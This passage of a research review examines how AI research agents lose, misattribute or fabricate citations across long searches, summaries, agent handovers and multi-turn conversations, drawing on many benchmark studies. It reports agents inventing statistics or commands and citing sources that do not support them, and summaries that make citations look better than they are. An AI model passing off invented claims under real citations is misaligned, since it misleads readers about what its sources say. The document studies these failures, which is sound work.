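Agents probably find the easiest facts first, which would explain some of the decline. The simulated search engine also returned nothing useful for broad queries, so real hit rates may differ. Neither study scored citations, but they suggest that a long search adds many on-topic passages that don't contain the fact the agent needs.

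### Naming the right document

Wu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Ref-Long*, tested whether models can identify which documents contain a particular item. They took essays of about 1,000 tokens and inserted five sentences into each, every one giving a number of stars that a penguin counted. The model had to list every essay in which the penguin counted, say, 12 stars. In the hardest version, GPT-4o gave a completely correct list 85% of the time with 8 essays, 43% with 16 and 19% with 24.

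Part of that fall comes from the scoring, because a longer list gives the model more chances to make a mistake. If the model judges each of M essays correctly with probability p, and its errors are independent, it gets the whole list right with probability p^M. GPT-4o's results correspond to a p of about 98% for 8 essays, 95% for 16 and 93% for 24. If p had stayed at 98%, the score for 24 essays would have been about 61%, so the model also got worse at judging individual essays.

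Instructing GPT-4o to keep a running index of numbers and essays as it read raised its score with 24 essays from 19% to 34%. Two PhD students got 92% on a sample of the same tasks. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and current models are much stronger, but GPT-5.1, from late 2025, still had trouble with long lists. *Crystal* (2026) asked models to rank all the references in a scientific paper by their influence on it. The models ranked nearly every reference when there were fewer than 40, but GPT-5.1 left out about 70 on average when there were 200 to 240. Unlike a model doing this ranking task, an agent writing a report doesn't have to mention every source it found.

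If models cite by matching names, as van Dort and Heuss found in Llama-3.1-8B, similar pages may be especially hard to tell apart. All three pages about the derailment would contain the same place and date, so matching those would not identify the page with the right number of injuries.

*BrowseComp-Plus* (2025) gives some evidence from real searches. It has 830 hard questions and a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents. People checked which documents contain the evidence for each answer. The same agents answered the questions with each of two search tools. In the table, precision is the share of cited documents that are evidence documents, and recall is the share of evidence documents that the agent cited.

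| Model | Search tool | Searches per question | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Weaker | 23.2 | 71.8% | 51.3% |
| GPT-5 | Stronger | 21.7 | 83.4% | 62.3% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Weaker | 11.2 | 35.1% | 22.3% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Stronger | 10.2 | 58.9% | 42.6% |
| o3 | Weaker | 25.9 | 86.7% | 51.0% |
| o3 | Stronger | 24.0 | 91.8% | 56.2% |

With the weaker tool, every model in the table searched slightly more and cited less accurately. One or two extra searches are unlikely to have caused such large drops, and o3, which searched the most, had the highest precision. The more obvious cause is that the weaker tool found less of the evidence. GPT-5 retrieved 62% of the evidence documents with the weaker tool and 79% with the stronger one, and in both cases it cited roughly four fifths of those it retrieved. Its lower recall with the weaker tool was therefore mostly a retrieval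 failure.

Comparisons based on the number of citations give conflicting results. Onweller and colleagues suggested overload partly because models that cited more tended to be less accurate. OpenAI's models gave the most citations, and the cited page supported the claim in 39% to 59% of cases, compared with 77% for Claude Opus 4.5. But models from different companies differ in many other ways. *Verified Misguidance* (2026) grouped answers from search-based models by how many citations they had. Failures of fidelity, where the answer misrepresents its source, fell from 33.7% in answers with one to five citations to 28.2% in those with 20 or more, while unsuitable sources rose from 22.4% to 31.7%.

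### Context rot in long searches

"Context rot" is the decline in a model's performance as its context gets longer. In *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied it in four open models on three sets of difficult search questions. The models could take up to 100 turns and had context windows of at least about 200,000 tokens. The researchers grouped the runs by context length in tokens and recorded whether each ended with a confident answer, an uncertain one, a statement that the model was giving up, or no answer because it had run out of turns or room.

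Accuracy fell sharply as the context grew. Wrong answers were more often confident in the shorter runs. In the longer runs, the models increasingly gave up or offered a wrong answer that they labeled as unverified, well before they reached the context limit.

The researchers ran each question five times to check whether this was only because harder questions take longer. Even on questions a model usually got right, many of its failed runs ended with the model giving up or giving an uncertain answer, so it had often stopped too early on a question it could solve. Among runs of similar length, these endings were generally more common when more steps had made no progress. Telling the models to keep searching made almost no difference.

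Shortening the context did help. The table shows accuracy averaged over the three sets of questions for two of the models.

| What happens to old material | Qwen3.5 | GLM-4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Everything stays in the context | 54.4% | 51.8% |
| The model summarises it when the context reaches a set length | 59.3% | 60.4% |
| The system deletes search results older than three turns | 60.1% | 59.9% |
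| Both deletion and summaries | 62.9% | 60.2% |
| Sub-agents do the searching and return only summaries | 64.9% | 57.5% |

These methods led the models to search more. On one set of questions, Qwen3.5 went from about 22 tool calls to 57 when it used sub-agents, and 30% of its runs ended without an answer. In a separate test, the researchers kept everything in the context, ran each question eight times and picked a final answer from the results. Excluding runs where the model ended by expressing doubt or giving up made the final answer more accurate by 2.6 to 4.9 percentage points on average, depending on the model and the method of picking.

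Xia and colleagues measured only answers, not citations, and the failures they describe don't fit the overload argument. A model that confuses two sources would probably give a wrong answer confidently, but confident errors were more typical of short runs. The remedies could also make citations worse, because the model can't check a sentence against a deleted page.

### Claims that rest on several documents

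A low citation score can mean that the model got the answer wrong, in which case no source could support it. *Citation Failure* (Buchmann and Gurevych, 2025) introduces CiteControl, a benchmark that separates this case from a failure to cite the right sources for a correct answer. One example asks when a coup took place in the capital of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Document 2 says that the capital is Kinshasa, and document 4 reports a coup there on 28 March 2004. A model that answers "1960" has the answer wrong, while one that gives the correct date but cites documents 3 and 4 has failed to cite document 2, which is needed to identify the capital.

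Every question in the benchmark has a known answer and set of evidence documents, so the benchmark doesn't need a judge model to decide whether a citation supports a claim. The main score is the share of the evidence documents that the model cites, measured only on questions it answered correctly. Only the first few citations count, so a model can't score well by citing everything.

The table shows four of the 18 models. MuSiQue questions require following a chain of two to four documents, as in the Kinshasa example. NeoQA questions are about invented news stories and require either following a chain or calculating something, such as the time between two events.

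| Model | One document (RepliQA) | Chain of documents (MuSiQue) | Chain or calculation (NeoQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100 | 87.0 | 93.8 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.6 | 80.5 | 91.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 99.8 | 76.1 | 81.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.6 | 54.3 | 61.6 |

All four models cited almost perfectly when one document was enough, and all did worse when the answer depended on several. If the score had also included wrong answers, GPT-5.2 would have scored 80.2 on MuSiQue, and about a third of its shortfall would have come from those wrong answers.

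Most models cited too few documents on these harder questions. They usually cited the document that stated the answer and missed those supporting the earlier steps. Most also did better on calculations than on chains of reasoning. Buchmann and Gurevych suggest that when one document contains the answer word for word, the model cites it and overlooks the others. Some of these omissions would matter little to readers, since many already know, for example, that Kinshasa is the capital of the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

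Smaller models can fail almost completely under a stricter score. When van Dort and Heuss gave Llama-3.1-8B 6,808 questions that each required several documents, it cited exactly the documents needed in only 0.1% of cases. Strengthening the internal components they had linked to citing raised this to 2.4%. The scoring probably missed some valid citations, such as those written out as "from Document 1".

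A model can also cite the wrong source for a well-supported answer. *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a benchmark of open research questions in biomedicine, found no detectable link between citing a wrong paper and failing its test for grounded answers. Of the grounded answers that cited a wrong paper, 73% also cited one that supported them.

Every CiteControl question came with about 20 documents, yet scores were lower on both sets of harder questions than on the one-document questions. The questions differed in how many documents the answer depended on and how it depended on them. These results matter for the argument about long searches because the lower scores can't be explained by a larger number of documents.

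The number of searches is confounded with the number of sources an answer needs. An agent that had to find the documents itself would search first for the capital and then for the coup, because the answer depends on two facts, and for the same reason the answer needs two citations. Comparing long searches with short ones may therefore partly compare answers that need several sources with answers that need one. Citation recall would then fall in longer searches even if the number of retrieved documents had no effect.

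Researchers could separate the two causes by keeping the question and its evidence documents the same and adding only irrelevant or similar documents. The penguin test comes close to this, but each number appeared in nearly a quarter of the essays, so adding essays also added correct answers.

### Several sources for the same fact

Citations can also look worse than they are when the same fact appears in several places. *One Fact, Many Places* (Yuan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) examined MMDocRAG, a benchmark in which models answer from 15 extracts and are scored on citing those on an official list. In 28% of the questions, an extract not on the list was enough by itself to establish a required fact, but a model that cited it lost marks.

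Giving credit for such copies raised the average citation F1 of 91 systems from 0.533 to 0.601. In the ranking, one version of Qwen2.5 rose from 20th to 4th, while GPT-4.1 mini fell from 10th to 21st. Claude did the original labelling, but two people reviewed a sample and found that it had missed copies more often than it had wrongly identified them.

A longer search will probably find more copies of the same fact. Any benchmark that compares citations with a fixed list, as *BrowseComp-Plus* does, could mark a correct citation wrong because it points to an unlisted copy. Scores could therefore fall as searches get longer, even if the citations are just as good. A judge that reads the cited page avoids this problem.

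When several pages support a claim, something other than support must determine which one the model cites. In *CITECHOICE*, Selvam and Ghosh (2026) tested whether presentation affects the choice. They recorded GPT-5.4 as it searched the web for everyday questions, then picked out 113 pairs of documents. The two documents in each pair came from the same search and appeared to support the same fact. A person later confirmed that both documents supported the fact in 103 of the pairs. For each pair, they rewrote one document either as continuous prose or with headings and lists, keeping the facts the same. They also swapped the order of the two documents. GPT-5.4 then wrote the final answer again from a record that was otherwise identical.

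The version with headings and lists received 0.50 more citations per answer (95% confidence interval 0.20 to 0.84) than the prose version, which averaged about 2.7. The total number of citations did not rise, and the other document in the pair lost almost none. Headings and lists raised the chance that the model cited the document at all by an estimated 4.5 percentage points, but the interval runs from −1.4 to 10.4, so the effect may be zero.

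A document's position in the search results had only a small effect on whether it was cited. Moving a document above its competitor raised its chance of a citation by 7.9 percentage points, and by 0.0 points in a separate set of 56 pairs. The gap was larger in the original searches, where GPT-5.4 cited 85.1% of the documents that first appeared at the top of the results and 42.8% of those that first appeared in fifth place. Most of that gap probably arose because search engines put better pages first.

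Because both documents supported the fact, citing either would normally count as correct, so the experiment provides little evidence about citation precision. Layout would matter more in a case like the derailment, where a model might cite a neatly formatted page with an outdated figure instead of the investigators' report. Selvam and Ghosh did not test this because they excluded pairs of documents that contradicted each other.

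They also measured how much citations vary by chance. When GPT-5.4 wrote an answer again from exactly the same record, its decision on whether to cite a given document changed 15% of the time. An experiment that generates only one answer per question at each search length needs many questions to distinguish a modest effect from this variation.

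## How summaries and handovers between agents lose sources

In experiments by Xia and colleagues, models answered more accurately when they summarised old search results or left the searching to sub-agents that reported back in notes. Both methods put citations at risk, because a model that rewrites its notes also has to carry over the link between each claim and its source.

### From a page to a report

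In the earlier example of the train derailment, the newspaper article (S4 below) reported 23 injuries and the investigators' report (S9) gave 31. The table shows what happens to the figure of 31 in an invented system where one agent searches, another takes notes and a third writes the final report.

| Stage | Text | Source attached |
|---|---|---|
| Page | The derailment injured 31 people. | The page itself |
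| Snippet | The derailment injured 31 people. | S9 |
| First note | 31 injured | S9 |
| Combined note | 31 injured (early count 23), line closed for six days | S4, S9 |
| Report | The derailment injured 31 people. | S4 |

Together, the two sources attached to the combined note support everything in it, but the note no longer shows which source supports which part. The writing agent needs only one of the facts and keeps the wrong citation marker for it. A note can also leave out a marker, or keep it while changing the claim, for example from 31 injuries to 31 deaths.

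Combined notes are hard to cite because a rewritten sentence often draws on several others. In *TROVE* (Zhu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025), people traced about 5,200 sentences from summaries and answers back to their source sentences. When the text drew on several documents, English sentences came from about two source sentences on average, and Chinese sentences from about three. One English sentence, about womb transplants in Sweden, combined five sentences from two news articles, so a citation to either article alone would have covered only part of it.

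### A simple model of the loss

Suppose a claim's link to its source survives each rewrite with probability p. The probability that it survives k rewrites is then:

P(k) = p^k

If a link has a probability p = 0.95 of surviving each rewrite, it has a 77% chance of surviving five. If a claim needs two sources, the chance that both links survive is 0.95^10, or 60%.

Here k is the number of rewrites, which doesn't necessarily increase with the number of searches. If ten searchers work in parallel and each hands over one note, every fact is rewritten as many times as it would be with one searcher. But if a single agent keeps summarising its own history, a fact from the first search may be rewritten every time the context fills up.

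The formula assumes that every link is equally likely to survive each rewrite, that losses are independent, and that nothing restores a lost link. If some links are more likely to survive than others, the formula overestimates the loss. Suppose half the links always survive and the other half survive each rewrite with probability 0.90. The average survival probability across the original links is 0.95 per rewrite, but 56% of them remain after 20 rewrites, compared with 36% under the formula, because most of the less durable links disappear early.

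Document editing shows a similar pattern. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) gave models pairs of instructions that should cancel out, such as splitting an accounting ledger into categories and then merging it again, and measured how much of the original content remained. The table compares their results with the formula's predictions, which are based on the loss over the first two edits.

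| Model | Left after 2 edits | Predicted after 20 | Measured after 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 72.2% | 80.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 55.6% | 71.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 55.0% | 73.1% |
| GPT-5 | 91.5% | 41.1% | 48.3% |

All 19 models kept more than the formula predicts. This may be partly because most of the documents had fewer than ten pairs of edits, so the same edits were repeated, and content that survived an edit once may well survive it again. The losses were still large. The documents contained no citations, so the test did not measure citation loss.

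Repair also changes the prediction. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, set up chains of eight agents in small text-based worlds with hidden rules. Each agent explored the world once and left a note of at most 300 characters for the next. With GPT-6.1 Sol, a fact that was correct in one note was also correct in the next 89% of the time, and a missing fact appeared in the next note 14% of the time. If r is the chance of repair and x the share of facts that a note has right, then:

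x in the next note = p·x + r·(1 − x)

Under this rule, x settles at r / (1 − p + r), which is 56% for these figures, rather than falling to zero. In the real notes, the share of facts that were right started at 30% and levelled off at about 50% by the fifth note.

Liu's agents could repair a note because each of them explored the world again. A search agent has a similar chance when a later search returns the same page, which happens with many pages. An agent that only edits other agents' notes has no such chance, so the original formula may suit it better. In an early experiment, *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025), models repeatedly translated their own or each other's output, and longer chains usually distorted the text more.

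### Testing each agent against its own inputs

Hirsch and colleagues offer the most direct evidence on where real systems lose sources. They examined the three open systems that ranked highest on DeepResearch Bench in May 2026: AI-Q from Nvidia, MS-Agent from ModelScope, and TrajectoryKit.

An ordinary citation check compares the final report with the web pages it cites, so it can't show which agent made a mistake. Hirsch and colleagues recorded everything each agent received and wrote, then tested its sentences against its own inputs. The test assumes that the inputs are correct, so an agent is not blamed for an error it inherited. GPT-5 mini carries out the test in four steps:

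1. Find the input passages that support the sentence. If they do not fully support it, the error is a **hallucination**.
2. Set aside any of those passages that had no citation. If the rest are not enough, the error is **uncited input reliance**.
3. Look for citations on the sentence itself. If it has none, the error is an **uncited output**.
4. Keep only the passages whose citations the sentence carried over. If they are not enough, the error is **insufficient citations**.

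In one uncited output, AI-Q's orchestrator paraphrased a note about Warren Buffett's 1992 letter to Berkshire Hathaway shareholders and dropped the link to the letter. In another output, which had insufficient citations, it gave figures on how long central banks hold certain reserves. The figures had come with a link to one World Bank document, but the orchestrator cited another, the same mistake as in the derailment example.

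To check the method, two people labelled each of 50 sentences from AI-Q, and a third settled their disagreements. The automatic test gave exactly the same label as they did for 76% of the sentences and found the same supporting passages in 75% of the relevant cases. Because the test and the people disagreed this often, small differences between agents are unreliable.

The differences were mostly large. The table shows how often each agent made an error in a sample of 110 to 200 sentences or extracts.

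| System | Agent and task | Model | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Q | Searcher, extracts from one page | Search service | 3.8% |
| AI-Q | Searcher, answer from several pages | Search service | 62.0% |
| AI-Q | Researcher, notes | Nemotron Nano 30B | 70.8% |
| AI-Q | Orchestrator, report | GPT-5.2 | 30.9% |
| MS-Agent | Searcher, summary of one page | GPT-5 nano | 0.9% |
| MS-Agent | Researcher, notes | GPT-5 mini | 46.6% |
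| MS-Agent | Reporter, draft | GPT-5 mini | 61.6% |
| MS-Agent | Orchestrator, final edits | GPT-5 | 16.8% |
| TrajectoryKit | Searcher, summary of one page | gpt-oss-20b | 14.9% |
| TrajectoryKit | Researcher, notes | gpt-oss-20b | 50.0% |
| TrajectoryKit | Orchestrator, report | gpt-oss-20b | 92.5% |

Agents that worked on one page at a time made few errors, even when they ran on a small model. The agent running GPT-5 nano, the weakest model in MS-Agent, had the lowest error rate. One reason is that when a summary covers a single page, the page's address applies to all of it, so the summary can have errors in its content but not a wrong citation marker.

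Agents that combined several pages did much worse. Most of the researcher agents' errors (79% in AI-Q and 92% in MS-Agent) were hallucinations, meaning claims in their notes that went beyond their inputs. Lost citation markers were more typical of the orchestrators in these two systems.

### Where errors in the final report began

On 20 tasks from DeepResearch Bench, citation recall was 58.7% for AI-Q, 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit. Hirsch and colleagues then traced each failed sentence backwards. They tested the agent that wrote it, and if that agent made no error, they moved to the agent that supplied the supporting passage. They stopped at the first error or when they reached a web page.

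| System | Errors traced to the orchestrator | Errors traced to other agents |
|---|---|---|
| AI-Q | 84.7% | Researcher 14.8%, searcher 0.4% |
| MS-Agent | 52.6% | Reporter 47.4% |
| TrajectoryKit | 100% | None |

The survival model does not fit these results. AI-Q has three stages, so under the model its recall of 58.7% implies a p of about 0.84 at each stage. Tracing errors backwards from the report should then attribute 39% of them to the orchestrator, 33% to the researcher and 28% to the searcher. The orchestrator's actual share was more than twice the predicted share, and the searcher's was almost zero.

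The model underestimates recall even when each stage has its own survival rate. Multiplying the success rates of AI-Q's extracts, researcher and orchestrator (96.2%, 29.2% and 69.1%) gives a predicted recall of about 19%, far below the actual recall. The same calculation gives about 17% for MS-Agent and 3% for TrajectoryKit, which are also too low.

Many errors in the notes never reach the report, or do no harm there. The orchestrator uses only some of the notes, and may choose the better ones. A sentence can also contain details that the agent writing it never received, and the full text of the cited page may still support them. In one AI-Q report, the orchestrator added details about Japanese consumers that were not in its inputs, and the page it cited discussed some of them.

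The tracing method also hides some early errors. If a researcher attaches the wrong page to a claim and the orchestrator then drops the marker, the trace stops at the orchestrator and misses the researcher's error. This could happen often, since AI-Q's researcher made an error in 70.8% of sampled sentences. The orchestrator made an error in 84.7% of the failed sentences that were traced, but fixing those errors would not necessarily have made all of those sentences correct.

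Some errors passed through the whole chain. In one AI-Q run, the searcher claimed that a new US Space Force office would add its tracking data to shared databases, which was not in any of the retrieved pages. The researcher repeated the claim with links to real articles that did not support it, and the orchestrator kept both the claim and the links. In another run, the researcher invented a set of commands for Google's cloud software and cited official documentation that did not support them. The orchestrator kept the citation but turned the commands into a vague statement about scheduling, which made the invention harder to spot.

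Agents in MS-Agent cite internal notes by code, and the orchestrator is supposed to replace each code with the web addresses stored in the note. The final report sometimes still contained codes such as "02e74b". Hirsch and colleagues discarded these citations because a reader can't follow them, even though the system still had a record of the sources.

About 95% of TrajectoryKit's final errors were hallucinations rather than lost links. Its orchestrator often invented a precise statistic and cited a source that did not contain it. TrajectoryKit's agents all run on the same small model, while AI-Q and MS-Agent use their strongest models for the orchestrator. Hirsch and colleagues think model strength explains much of the difference in error types, but they did not swap models between roles to test this.

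### Starting from the earliest error

In *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026) traced errors forwards through the visible search histories of six research agents. They linked a later error to an earlier one if the earlier claim implied the later claim, or if the agent had based its next step on the earlier claim. For the agents from Google and OpenAI, more than 57% of the errors linked to later ones came in the first third of the run. These links show possible dependence, since an agent could have made the later error anyway.

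The two results are compatible, because an early mistake can spread through a search and the agent writing the report can add its own citation error to the same sentence.

Zhan and colleagues also separated fabrication, where nothing the agent retrieved supports a claim, from misattribution, where the cited source doesn't support it but another retrieved source may. Misattribution is the closest measure here of a lost link between a claim and its source. It affected 7.5% of claims from OpenAI's agent, the lowest rate, and 21.4% from an open Salesforce agent, the highest. Fabrication affected between 9.8% and 15.1%. Zhan's team had selected most of the 100 tasks because other agents made many errors on them, so rates on ordinary tasks are probably lower.

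### Two small changes to AI-Q

Based on their results, Hirsch and colleagues made two separate changes to AI-Q. AI-Q's researcher normally hands over its notes, followed by the original search extracts. The first change made it hand over only the extracts. The second added a sentence to the orchestrator's instructions telling it not to use information without a citation.

They tested both on 50 tasks. The figures after ± are standard errors, which estimate how much each average might vary by chance.

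| Version | Citation recall | Citation precision | Report quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.5 ± 3.9 | 87.6 ± 3.0 | 52.6 ± 0.4 |
| Extracts instead of notes | 69.7 ± 4.1 | 94.1 ± 2.0 | 52.4 ± 0.7 |
| Added instruction | 69.6 ± 3.2 | 91.0 ± 2.3 | 52.6 ± 0.6 |

Both changes seem to help without lowering quality, but the evidence is weak. If we treat the versions as independent samples, the gains of about 5 points in recall have standard errors of 5 to 6 points. The largest gain, 6.5 points in precision from using extracts, is a little less than two standard errors. Comparing the versions task by task could give a clearer result, since all three answered the same questions, but the published figures don't include that comparison.

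The first change is the better test of whether rewriting loses sources, because the orchestrator already had the extracts. The change removed the rewritten notes and added no new evidence. Precision rose, as we would expect if the notes had been causing incorrect citations.

The second change reduced uncited sentences from 48% of the errors to 13%. But the orchestrator's citation errors of all kinds fell only from 70% to 60%, so incomplete citations and reliance on uncited notes must have made up a larger share. The researcher's share of final errors rose from 14.8% to 23.0%. The change may have exposed hidden errors in the notes, but any reduction in the orchestrator's errors would also raise the researcher's share.

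### When an agent summarises its own history

A single agent can also lose sources through compaction, in which a model replaces the older part of the agent's history with a summary when the context gets too long. The agent then continues from that summary, which becomes part of the input to the next summary.

In *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, Min and Chen (2026) studied the summaries that OpenClaw, an open agent system, produced during everyday tasks in simulated apps. A judge model checked whether the information in each of 26,881 summary entries came from the apps' output or the previous summary. It found neither source for 17.9% of the entries.

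| Section of the summary | Entries | No source found |
|---|---|---|
| Exact identifiers | 14,444 | 3.4% |
| Constraints and rules | 4,183 | 11.1% |
| Decisions | 4,270 | 21.0% |
| Open to-do items | 2,600 | 67.7% |
| Pending user requests | 1,384 | 86.1% |

These figures overstate the problem. The judge tended to miss real sources, and the user's original instructions did not count as a source, which probably explains much of the last row. Entries without a source were also correct nearly as often as those with one (90.6% against 92.2%). Many of the entries without a source were plans, which the compressor had to write itself because OpenClaw's prompt requires them.

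These errors still led agents to take wrong actions. In one task, a user asked the agent to send a friend the film titles the friend had requested. The summary shortened this to sending the list of films, so the agent sent every title it had found. Min and Chen traced 29 of 35 failed runs to an action that followed a specific summary entry, and the earlier output supported only 4 of those entries. Deleting entries without a source raised the share of tasks that agents solved in all three attempts by 2.1 to 8.9 percentage points.

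The low rate for exact identifiers is encouraging for citations, because OpenClaw keeps web addresses and file names in that section. But decisions are kept in a separate section, so an address can survive even when the summary no longer shows which claim it supports.

The method also accepts the previous summary as a source. If the compressor's output includes a fabricated entry, that entry therefore counts as sourced if it appears again in the next summary. This may partly explain why the share of entries without a source fell from 29.2% in first summaries to 12.6% in third and later ones.

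Summarising can also make citation scores misleading. Mody (2026), in *The Attribution-Compression Frontier in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, had Qwen2.5-7B answer questions from summaries about 8% as long as the retrieved passages. Citation precision was 0.86 when a classifier checked the answers against the summaries, but 0.12 when it checked them against the original passages. When the model answered from the full passages, precision was 0.51. Checking only against the summaries would therefore have made summarising appear to improve the citations, which Mody calls "attribution laundering".

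The figure of 0.12 is probably too low. The summaries had no source markers, so the software inferred where each part came from by looking for a single source sentence that supported it. It found one for only about 41% of the summary text, and could have missed parts that drew on two sentences. No person checked the results.

Mody also tested extracts, which keep selected sentences word for word with their source identifiers. The extracts used about a quarter of the text and gave a precision of 0.49, close to the result for full passages. But the answers were less complete, containing an average of 26% of the expected short answers, down from 34%.

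Compression also has benefits. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026), a theoretical model of agent systems, assumes that a handover introduces errors but also shortens the next agent's context, which can make its later steps more reliable.

What an agent can read when it writes a summary also affects how much is lost. Liu compared notes written from the previous note and the latest attempt with notes written from the full record of all attempts, both limited to 300 characters. In the worlds where handovers had reduced performance the most, access to the full record recovered 70% of the lost performance for GPT-6.1 Sol and 82% for GPT-6 Astra. Asking for a more structured note helped little. The agents in this experiment had to work out rules from several attempts, which is harder than copying a web address, so the gain for citations could be smaller. Keeping the full record would at least let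 an agent look up a source that an earlier summary had dropped.

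## Citations over a long conversation

When an agent condenses its search history, a summary replaces the original pages. In a conversation, the model's earlier replies can similarly replace the retrieved passages, because some systems fetch new passages for each message and drop the old ones.

*Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* includes an example in which a user wants to know when a series of *The Real Housewives* began. The user identifies the series as the one from the largest city of the state where the radio station WEKL transmits, and gives these details over four messages. After the second message, which names only the franchise, the search returns pages on the New York and Atlanta series, and Llama-3.3-70B mentions both premiere dates. After the fourth message, which names WEKL, the search returns a page on the station, which is in Georgia, and four general pages about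 the United States and its borders. The model correctly answers that the Atlanta series began on 7 October 2008.

The date came from a page the search had returned two messages earlier. According to the study's formula, the model receives the conversation so far plus the passages for the latest message, so the only text in its input with that date was probably its own earlier reply. The study did not ask for citations. If it had, the model would have had no suitable passage to cite, unless its earlier reply had recorded the source.

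Citation markers can also become ambiguous. If each search numbers its passages from 1, a "[2]" in an old reply and a "[2]" in the new one refer to different documents.

### Finding evidence for later questions

To build *MTRAG*, people held 110 conversations with a live retrieval system, averaging 7.7 questions each, and corrected its results and answers as they went. The best search method's top five results included 89% of the relevant passages for opening questions, but only 47% for later questions. Both figures come from tests that included a step to rewrite vague follow-ups before the search.

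Vague wording explains little of the drop. Among later questions, recall was 48% for those that made sense on their own and 42% for those that didn't. How the benchmark was built may matter more, because the later questions may have been harder to search for. Opening questions came from existing datasets or from documents chosen in advance, while annotators deliberately varied the later questions and ran their own searches for relevant passages.

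Other datasets don't show a consistent decline. *Comprehensive Comparison of RAG Methods Across Multi-Domain Conversational QA* (2026) measured retrieval turn by turn on eight of them. Retrieval got steadily worse on two datasets where the topic switches, improved on two where the context stays consistent, and showed no difference up to the fifth turn on the other four.

Better retrieval would not solve the whole problem. In *MTRAG*, models given the correct passages still nearly always answered opening questions better than later ones. These scores compare the models' answers with reference answers and do not assess citations.

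### A question that arrives in pieces

*Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* avoids the problem of harder follow-ups by asking the same question in different ways. The researchers took 750 questions, most of which require combining several facts. GPT-4o-mini split each question into an opening message stating what the user wants to know and a series of clues, and people reviewed every split. Ten models then answered the questions in 1.5 million simulated conversations, with seven retrieval methods and without retrieval.

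The table gives averages with retrieval. Answer F1 measures word overlap between the model's answer and the reference answer, and is unrelated to citation F1. The evidence columns leave out one of the seven retrieval methods.

| How the question arrives | Evidence found by the last search | Evidence found by all searches | Answer F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original question | 56.7% | 56.7% | 43.6 |
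| All the clues in one message | 49.2% | 49.2% | 37.8 |
| One clue per message, searching with all the user's messages | 51.3% | 55.8% | 38.5 |
| One clue per message, searching with the latest message | 43.2% | 61.0% | 36.5 |

Splitting the question across messages lowered the score by 5.1 points when the search used all the user's messages, and by 7.1 when it used only the latest. But putting all the clues in one message lowered it by 5.8 points, so on average the rewording accounts for the loss in the third row.

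This average combines a gain and a loss from giving the clues separately. BM25, a keyword search, lost 11.7 points from the rewording but regained 5.2 when the clues arrived separately, because later searches found evidence that a single search had missed. HippoRAG, which picks out names before it searches, lost only 1.4 points from the rewording but another 3.4 when the clues arrived separately. The scoring also favors conversations, because a model can make several attempts and only the best one counts.

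In the last row, the searches together found more evidence than the search with the original question, yet the answers were worse. The researchers conclude that models often fail to combine evidence from separate turns. They also searched with all the user's messages and compared matched runs where the search had found all the supporting passages for both versions of the question. The conversations still scored 11.6 points lower.

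Another explanation is possible, at least for the last row. If the model's context contains only the latest passages, as the formula implies, it held on average 43.2% of the evidence after the final search, even though earlier searches had found more. In that case, keeping the old passages in context might improve the answers, and would also let the model cite them.

The researchers attribute the decline more to unreliability than to reduced ability. They ran each conversation five times, measuring aptitude as the 90th percentile of the scores and unreliability as the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. When the search used all the user's messages instead of the original question, aptitude was only 1.9 points lower, but the 10th percentile was 8.2 points lower, so unreliability rose from 13.4 to 19.7 points.

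Agentic retrieval reduced the loss. With Plan-on-Graph, a model breaks the question into parts and decides which links to follow through a network of facts. Splitting the question across messages lowered this method's score by only 2.0 points, though the loss grew to 10.0 points when it searched with only the latest message. However, it scored 33.4 on the original questions, about the same as the weakest retrieval methods, and needed about 22 model calls per search.

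### Noise from earlier replies

A model's own earlier replies can also lead it to answer wrongly. *KnowMT-Bench* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 801 questions on medicine, finance and law. Each model answered each question once with no earlier conversation, and once at the end of a conversation of two to five turns in which it had written all the earlier replies. Software broke the final answer into separate statements and compared them with a list of required facts.

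Most models were less accurate at the end of a conversation, but accuracy did not fall steadily as conversations got longer. If context rot were the main cause, accuracy should have been lowest in the longest conversations. Chen, Huang and colleagues instead attribute the drop to "contextual noise" from the model's earlier replies. When they replaced a weaker model's replies with GPT-4o's, the weaker model's final answer improved. This fits their explanation, but GPT-4o's replies may also have contained useful facts that the weaker model lacked.

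Retrieval removed most of the decline in a test on Qwen2.5-7B. Without retrieval, the model's factual F1, which combines the accuracy and completeness of an answer, was 19.7 for a single question and 17.2 after a conversation. With retrieval, it was 42.9 for a single question and 43.2 after a conversation with a search at every turn. That gain, in one small model, is too small to show an improvement, although the paper describes it as reversing the decline. Searching only at the last turn gave 42.6, so most of the benefit came from having evidence for the final question.

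### Citation drift without retrieval

A model can also change its references from one reply to the next. In *Citation Drift*, Ram (2025) gave four Llama models 12 paragraphs based on 36 real scientific papers. The models had no retrieval. Over five turns, each model summarised a paragraph and listed its main references, explained how each reference supported the claims, rewrote the text for graduate students, rewrote it for a 12-year-old, and added three related papers. There were 48 of these conversations, though the paper reports 240 because it counts each turn separately.

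Stability is the number of references that two consecutive replies share, divided by the number of distinct references across both. Fabrication is the share of references that are invented or incorrect.

| Model | Stability | Fabrication |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.481 | 37.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.057 | 29.3% |
| Llama 3.3 8B | 0.000 | 76.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.000 | 85.6% |

These figures warrant caution. The final task requires new papers, so even a perfect model that started with three references would score 0.5 on that step. The paper also reports a "drift rate", which by its definition should equal 1 minus stability. For Maverick that would be 0.519, but the reported value is 0.197. The reported drift rates for the other three models don't match the definition either.

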